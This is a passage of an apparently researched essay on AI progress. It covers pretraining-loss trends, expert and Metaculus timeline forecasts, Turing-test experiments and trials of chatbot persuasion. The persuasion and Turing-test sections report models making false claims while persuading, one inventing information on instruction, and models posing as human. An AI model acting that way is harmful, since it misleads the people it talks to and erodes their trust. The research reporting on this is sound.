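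That is still short of half, eight months after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. The two figures come from different companies' models and different kinds of task, but the contrast supports Naam on how capable the models are. It gives less support to anyone who denies rapid progress, since success on these untidy tasks doubled in seven months and rose even faster on those of four to eight hours, from 13 to 35 per cent.

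### The faster fall in loss during 2026

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It needs no human timings or pass mark, and a company can compute it as easily for a weak model as for a strong one. In November 2026 OpenAI published its own record of this loss, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code that the models had not trained on. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the figure is the loss averaged over all tokens. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's mathematical results began, gives the right token a typical probability of 47 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for GPT-3.5.

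*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. The simple scaling law does not predict this acceleration if computation grows by the same factor every year, because loss then falls by the same percentage each year and the yearly fall gets slightly smaller.

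The figure of seven needs some care, however, because the earlier average of 0.022 a year combines a steep drop with a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in about a year. But as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nearly three years earlier. The pace of 2026 is only about twice as fast as the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

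gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the plateau explains the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and accumulated computing power at once. On this reading, much of the fall is delayed progress, and the rate should drop when the backlog runs out. OpenAI's own explanation is close to this. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

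The measurement may also distort the trend. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss per token even if ability stays the same. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The sample is small and consists of code, so a model trained on more code could improve on it without getting better at anything else.

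Even a perfect measure of loss would miss what reinforcement learning adds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss record and describing the drawbacks of relying on loss. Kaplan, the physicist behind the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The comparison of OpenAI's models below comes from his article, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports it, and its scores use Anthropic's version of the ECI.

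| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the ECI. At the index's older rate of 6 points a year, that is more than three years of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. These comparisons are strong evidence that the acceleration of 2024 came from something added after pretraining, and they count against the idea that mastery of text alone determined the rate of progress from then on.

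Pretraining still matters. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and the advances of 2026 came with much lower losses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate the contribution of better text prediction from that of everything else, using reasoning models with downloadable weights. At a fixed pretraining loss, their ECI scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the frontier of such models, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent. Roughly half of their progress therefore came from better text prediction. Ivanov warns that the split may be different in the closed models of the leading companies.

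### No common scale with chess

All of these indices score only language models. Deep Blue accepts only chess positions, so it cannot attempt any of the ECI's questions, and a score of zero would not measure how great an advance it was in 1997. A chess rating has the opposite problem, since it would rank GPT-4 far below Deep Blue. The indices can show that language models improved faster after 2024 than before, but they cannot compare GPT-4 with Deep Blue or show whether language was the larger step.

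These records also start late. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models begins with GPT-4, so it cannot show any jump from earlier models to GPT-4. OpenAI's published losses begin with GPT-3.5, because predicting code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Only METR's record goes back to 2019, and it consists mainly of software tasks, which were not the main reason ChatGPT became popular.

Years ahead of trend is the closest thing to a common unit for comparing these jumps. By that measure, AlexNet's jump of about three years was larger than GPT-4's nine months. But the amount of improvement in a year varies between fields and periods. When the length of task a model can handle doubles every seven months, a model that arrives nine months early can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the trend predicted. Image recognition improved slowly before 2012, and three years of progress at that rate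 reduced error by about 7 percentage points.

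## How forecasters reacted to each milestone

Forecasts let us compare milestones without a common scale of ability. If a milestone teaches informed people something new about the future of AI, the dates they predict should change soon afterwards, whether the milestone was in Go or in conversation. This comparison requires predictions from before and after each milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists earlier expert surveys, but they begin only in 2009, too late to include Deep Blue.

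### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts put nearly the same questions to AI researchers who had recently published at leading conferences. The main question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. They also had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and assume that science would continue without major disruption.

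Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within set periods (10, 20 and 40 years in 2023). AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent. A smaller group answered a similar question about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

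| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The headline date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years in the third survey, little more than a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nearly four months after the second survey closed and about ten months before the third opened. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The timing is consistent with the idea that progress in language changed researchers' minds after progress in game-playing had not.

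However, the half of that idea about games has little support. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and the first survey opened seven weeks after the match ended, so the date of 2061 already includes any effect the match had. A survey from 2012–13 can't serve as a baseline from before the match. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) notes that respondents to that survey were forecasting a less demanding kind of machine, one able to do most professions as well as a typical person.

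In the surveys, the headline date barely moved after AlphaZero in 2017 or AlphaFold 2 in 2020. It also barely moved after GPT-3, the first language model that could do many tasks on request, which appeared in 2020 too. The contrast is therefore between 2023 and everything before it. A stable date can also mean that progress went about as researchers expected, not that nothing impressed them.

Survey respondents also said whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time there. In 2016, soon after AlphaGo, 67 per cent chose the second half, compared with 56 per cent in 2022 and 60 per cent in 2023. The sense of acceleration was therefore strongest before language models became prominent.

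### Whether opinion really moved

The three surveys had largely different respondents. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. In 2023 AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues instead of two. This probably made little difference, since researchers who had published in the original two made up 58 per cent of the new sample and answered much as the others did. Respondents also had to have published in 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have drawn many of them into the field.

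Differences in where respondents studied could also explain the thirteen-year shift. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint on the later surveys, puts the gap between Asia and everywhere else at 11 years. With a gap of that size, even a sample educated entirely in Asia would not explain the whole shift.

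The wording of the question appears to have affected forecasts more than ChatGPT did. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year for a given probability expected HLMI in 17 years, while those asked for the probability by a given year expected it in 34. This gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and worked one out on the spot. But a bias that affects every survey equally mostly cancels when surveys are compared. Among respondents asked to name years, the forecast moved 12.5 years closer between 2022 and 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4).

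Respondents in 2023 put full automation of labour 69 years later than HLMI, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one possibility they raise is that people answered the question about full automation only after considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the two sets of answers, changed some of the statistical methods and got 2073 instead of 2047. Adamczewski also found that the earlier date had received far more publicity.

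The forecast of 2047 is a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive, but there is better evidence that opinion shifted. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Part of the change for full automation reversed a previous delay, because that date had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022. The date for a 10 per cent chance of HLMI moved only two years earlier in 2023 and was still later than in 2016.

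### Essays, poker and Angry Birds

AI Impacts also asked about 32 individual tasks, some of which AI has since done. The table gives forecasts for the tasks most relevant to comparing language with games. The first column of dates shows the combined 2016 answers from Grace and colleagues, converted to calendar years. The other columns come from Alexander, who judged in June 2023 which tasks AI had done.

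| Task | 2016 forecast, combined | 2016 forecast, Alexander | 2022 forecast, Alexander | Done by June 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 2023 | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
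| Translate like a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2022 | 2020 | 2025 | No |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | No |

Alexander marvels that the 2016 respondents were exactly right about when AI would be able to write school essays, but their combined forecast was 2026, about three years too late. This is probably because Alexander used only the answers from the half of respondents who named years, and they tended to give earlier dates.

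AI answered questions and wrote essays one to four years earlier than the combined forecasts predicted. It won at poker roughly on time and missed the predicted dates for StarCraft and Angry Birds. This is some evidence that AI did better at language than researchers expected, but not at games. However, AI Impacts had asked when a leading laboratory could do each task within a year if it chose to, while Alexander recorded whether anyone had actually done it. Companies that could sell chatbots had little reason to train AI to excel at Angry Birds, so a missed date may reflect a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability.

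The 2022 forecasts did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI achieved nine tasks early and none late. For eight of the nine, respondents had given AI less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding so soon. Alexander credits five of them, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years, to ChatGPT, which appeared within months of the survey.

Yet some of this came from not knowing what AI had already done. The program Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the respondents still predicted that achievement for 2027. They also predicted 2025 for two tasks that Alexander considers done in 2021, including writing simple sorting programs in Python. Each respondent had published in some branch of AI, but most had no reason to follow poker. If a forecaster doesn't know what AI can already do, its next success will seem sudden even when it follows the trend.

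Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of only one year. Among people who named years, seven tasks moved earlier by a statistically significant amount. Five of these involved language or speech, such as transcribing accented speech and writing a bestseller, and none was a game. With 32 tasks, one or two would probably reach significance by chance, but the averages show the same pattern. Forecasts moved about 2.7 years closer for the eleven language and speech tasks and about 0.8 years closer for the seven games.

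Forecasts for whole occupations changed even more unevenly. The forecast date for automating AI research moved 22 years closer, while the date for truck driving did not change. The date for AI research had been much further off, so it had more room to move. Still, the difference is consistent with researchers seeing the new language models as evidence about work done by reading and writing, but not about driving.

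By Alexander's figures, the largest changes in forecasts came between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and concerned mathematics. The forecast date for AI to prove publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, and the date for it to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, moved from 2051 to 2027. The overall forecast stayed steady in those years despite these large revisions. Forecasts for many easier tasks moved later, so the typical date slipped by three years. Alexander attributes this to forecasters' habit of giving the same number of years, such as "about six years", whatever the current year is.

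### People who forecast for points

On the forecasting website Metaculus, users gain or lose points as questions resolve, and the site gives more weight to those with good records. Users can revise their forecasts at any time, so their reactions are easier to date than those of researchers who answer once every few years. On one popular question, users predict when an AI will be able to pass the SAT (an American college entrance test), interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test.

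Alexander reports that the predicted date started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and fell steeply again around April 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little effect on it, at least up to June 2023.

Users mostly attributed the 2022 drop to a Google paper on PaLM, a language model less famous than ChatGPT. PaLM confirmed that larger models kept improving as scaling laws predicted, though it was not a new kind of system. A month later DeepMind described Gato, which was also less famous than ChatGPT. This single network could play Atari games, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

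Researchers and Metaculus users thus changed their minds at different times. The PaLM paper came out two months before the 2022 survey began, yet the researchers' headline date in that survey was still 2060. The researchers were answering a harder question, about every human task, so the two groups' dates aren't directly comparable. But if ChatGPT had shown something that no earlier system could, Metaculus users should have reacted to it too. A simpler explanation is that Metaculus users had been following the papers, while many researchers who didn't work on language had not.

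The Metaculus question also favours language, because most of its tests involve words. A better language model therefore brings the date closer even if it isn't evidence of general ability. Later forecasts are harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues quote a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025 for another Metaculus question about general AI. Both GPT-4 and the first reasoning models appeared in between, and two values aren't enough to tell which of them mattered.

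### Forecasts since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions many of the same people repeatedly, which avoids the problem of changing respondents. Its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists answered using a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

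These changes are modest, but they cannot be due to new respondents. They also came three years after GPT-4, when fluent conversation was no longer new, so something other than mastery of language must have prompted them.

The panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) surprisingly late. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

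The date of 2050 leaves out the other 20 per cent. An overall chance of 50 per cent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which falls in about 2057 on a straight line between the expert's two dates. That is ten years later than the researchers' 2047 for HLMI, even though this AGI needs no physical skill and can cost more than a human worker. The groups and questions differ, so the gap doesn't show that experts have lost confidence since 2023, but it is a reason to treat the fall to 2047 as less settled.

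The panel was too cautious about near-term progress. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success, up from 1.5 hours when the round began. On 8 May, 18 days into the round, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, so about 84 per cent of the rise expected by December had already occurred.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) also found that 18 months of forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd is a panel member and made more aggressive predictions than most.

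| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd attributes some of the misses to the faster trend that began in 2024. Nobody knew in early 2025 whether it would last, so Todd often predicted a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by this time.

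The forecasters' largest error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026, 28 years sooner, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. The Riemann proof might not count under AI Impacts' strict wording, which requires the AI to work without further human input, because Levent Alpöge guided the approach. Even so, a reader of the 2024 forecast would hardly have expected it. The researchers surveyed had been using fluent chatbots for two years, but that had not prepared them for such fast progress in mathematics.

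### What surprise can prove

A change of forecast shows that people learned something, but they may have learned it late. The errors about poker and the earlier fall on Metaculus both suggest that some researchers were reacting in 2023 to earlier developments. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Alexander quotes as a forecaster then working at OpenAI, says that a spectacular event also makes people return to a question they have neglected. They then change their answer because they have thought harder about it, even if they learned little from the event itself.

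Even a forecaster with an explicit model revises it for several reasons at once. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, used the computing power of the human brain to estimate that transformative AI would most likely arrive around 2052. Two years later Cotra moved the date to 2040, for four reasons. By Alexander's count, about one and a half of them were that GPT models had been more impressive than expected. The rest were an easier definition of transformative AI and corrections to other parts of the model.

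A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a shift in forecasts as large as the one in 2023 had an 80 per cent chance if language was a real threshold, and a 60 per cent chance if it was not, because publicity would make researchers reconsider anyway. After seeing the shift, someone who had put the probability of a threshold at 50 per cent should raise it only to 57 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.4).

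Forecasts made after 2022 were too pessimistic about mathematics, programming and revenue. This counts against the idea that fluent text led forecasters in general to overestimate the models. It could still have made their long-range forecasts too optimistic, but nobody can check those yet.

Surprise is also a poor way to pick out one decisive step, because forecasters repeatedly underestimated progress. Question answering in 2022 and research mathematics in 2026 both arrived earlier than they expected, so if early arrival proved a threshold, there would have been at least two. The forecasting error was larger for mathematics.

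A lack of surprise also doesn't show that a milestone was minor. The physicists who built Fermi's reactor expected it to sustain a chain reaction, and it was still a threshold. Metaculus users may have barely reacted to ChatGPT because they had already allowed for something like it, so their muted reaction is not evidence that language was a small step.

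## Experiments on whether machine language passes for human and persuades

If language gives AI an influence over people that game-playing programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo never had, randomised trials should be able to measure it. Researchers have run such trials on tens of thousands of people, testing how well a machine passes for a person, how far it changes opinions and behaviour, and, less thoroughly, how attached users become to it.

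### The three-party Turing test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes in full the two five-minute experiments that provide the evidence that GPT-4.5 can pass for a person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge saw the conversations with the person and the machine side by side. The machine's messages arrived after a delay that depended on their length, so that judges could not identify it by its speed.

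This design is harder for the machine than a chat with one partner, because the judge can compare the machine directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. In earlier three-party tests, judges detected older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and added background such as recent news. The longer set also described a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often, in per cent, judges picked the machine as the human.

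| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

A score of 50 per cent means that judges did no better than chance. Careless judges would produce the same score, which is why the researchers included ELIZA. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) explains that if judges can spot ELIZA but not a language model, this is probably because the model imitates people well, not because the judges believe anything they read. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's prediction about five-minute conversations did not set a pass mark.

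The persona made a large difference. Ben Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how to do so. Every program needs instructions of some kind, and Jones and Bergen note that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This weakens the objection that the person who wrote the instructions passed the test.

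The table also shows that GPT-4o had no persona when it was compared with ELIZA. In an earlier test, where judges talked to one partner at a time, they took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77 per cent of the time. Its low score here therefore reflects its instructions as much as its ability.

The median five-minute conversation had only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 people from Prolific and conversations fixed at 15 minutes. The median rose to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. GPT-5 scored well below GPT-4.5's 76 per cent among Prolific participants, but the extra time may not be the reason, because the model had also changed.

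*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a replication in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to expose the machine. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. That is close to chance, but with so few games their true accuracy could be anywhere from about one-third to two-thirds.

The evidence that machines pass for people is strong for short text exchanges but does not yet extend to speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73 per cent of the time, and about 84 per cent of the time when one speaker was a machine.

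### What the judges went by

Turing imagined an interrogator asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In the five-minute experiments, judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often cited style, such as a typing error, as the reason for their verdict. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when a partner didn't know something that any AI would know.

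This helps explain how a machine could seem more human than a person. Judges compared each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 had instructions on how to match their idea of a person, while the human participants had none. Cameron Jones concludes in Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* that a pass is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of intelligence. A pass does show that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short text conversation, which matters a great deal for fraud.

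People also tend to credit fluent text with a mind, which researchers call the ELIZA effect. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, found evidence that people's attitudes to a talking machine depend partly on their own drives and assumptions. *Passed the Turing Test* adds that Turing similarly wrote in 1948 that judgements of intelligence depend as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing judged. The writer Rusty Foster, quoted in Popular Science, argues that people credit fluent text with a mind because, until recently, coherent language always came from somebody who was thinking, so nobody had to learn to separate language from thought.

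But many judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it was too sarcastic or rude to match their idea of an AI, not because they were credulous. Such judgements depend on what people expect of machines, so they will change as people get used to chatbots. In these experiments, though, judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting them.

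### Changing opinions

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the trial that first drew wide attention to persuasion by chatbots. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. A comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts could do little to change them. In 2026, Costello and other co-authors reported that models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories.

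If a chatbot persuades people by answering their particular reasons, personal data might make it even more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Each of the 900 participants held a short debate against either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received data such as the participant's age and politics. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 per cent of the time.

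This result became standard evidence that AI can tailor its arguments to each voter, but it doesn't show that having personal data helped. Showing that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The researchers had reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error. In the corrected estimate, personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

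In a far larger trial, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) assigned 76,977 British adults to conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after conversations that averaged nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points to its effect, and no method of doing so added more than one point. Tailored messages are therefore a much smaller worry than many people assumed, at least in a single conversation about politics.

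Larger models were more persuasive, but size helped slowly. Across the models in the trial, the relationship was roughly:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in training computation)

Ten times the computation adds 1.59 points, and a hundred times adds about 3.2. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently after pretraining. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an earlier experiment, found a similar pattern for single written messages. These figures show no sign of a size threshold beyond which a model suddenly becomes irresistible.

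Training a model to persuade can also make up for its small size. Hackenburg's group trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, matching an unmodified GPT-4o from 2024. A model of that size can run on a good laptop, so anyone with modest means could use one without a large company's permission.

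*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer models with a campaign video, because campaigns already have other ways to persuade. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. The models raised the share of supporters by 20.3 points and the video by 13.5. This comparison can help a campaign choose between the two, but it doesn't isolate why the models persuaded more people, because the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words and answered the participant's replies.

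### The number of claims

The most successful of eight strategies in the 2025 trial was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. But Chen, Kalla and Le found that the same instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

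The models were less accurate when they persuaded by making many factual claims. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78 per cent with other instructions to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, accuracy fell because a model asked to produce many facts quickly soon runs out of good ones.

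The strongest test of this explanation is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The effects are in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

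| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. They made more claims afterwards, but the rise in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Board game players, in comparison, have improved by studying machines that beat them.

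An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants rated the slower AI as more humanlike, although it persuaded them less. Seeming human is evidently different from being persuasive, and a good score on a Turing test is a poor guide to how persuasive an AI is.

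The AI's win over the debaters thus resembles Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, because in both cases the margin came from speed. But Deep Blue would have played terribly if slowed to two positions a second, whereas the slowed AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world.

In the trial against experts, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If listeners can't filter out falsehoods, the accuracy of what they hear depends on whoever builds and instructs the model.

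### Actions, and what remains months later

Changing an opinion on a 100-point scale costs participants no money. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had worked for this charity for seven years, but they normally meet people face to face, and here they could only type.

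Petitions are a somewhat more serious test, because people have to give their names and email addresses. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a conversation of about seven minutes with a chatbot increased signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. Versions of the chatbot that changed opinions more did not reliably get more signatures, though the two experiments compared only 15 and eight versions, respectively, too few to rule out a moderate link. Most of the increase in signing came from people who had already supported the petition. The chatbot was mainly getting sympathisers to act, which is how campaigns win many elections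 but differs from changing what a population believes.

Claims about culture depend even more on how long the effects last. In the 2025 trial, 36 to 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained one month after conversations with GPT-4o. In the trial against experts, 2,782 people answered again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about one-seventh of its original size, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

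An effect that lasts for months after fifteen minutes of conversation is still remarkable, and it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But the trials tested only one conversation or a few, while some people now talk to a chatbot every day. No trial has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether later conversations only replace what has faded.

### Attachment to chatbots

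Harari's argument about the power of language rests partly on intimacy, since people listen to those they feel close to. The main controlled evidence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least a few minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

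People who used the chatbot more than they had to were worse off on these measures by the end. But the researchers had assigned the voice and the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, heavy use may make people lonelier, or both. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks with one is better or worse than four weeks without. The trial does permit causal conclusions about the voice and type of conversation, but their effects were much weaker, and an engaging voice did not reliably make people dependent.

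Other studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness in the short term, and some users become strongly attached to them. Research on Replika, a companion chatbot, found that dependent users often believed it had needs and emotions that they had to attend to. This is a more serious form of the ELIZA effect, because users feel obliged to care for the machine as well as crediting it with a mind.

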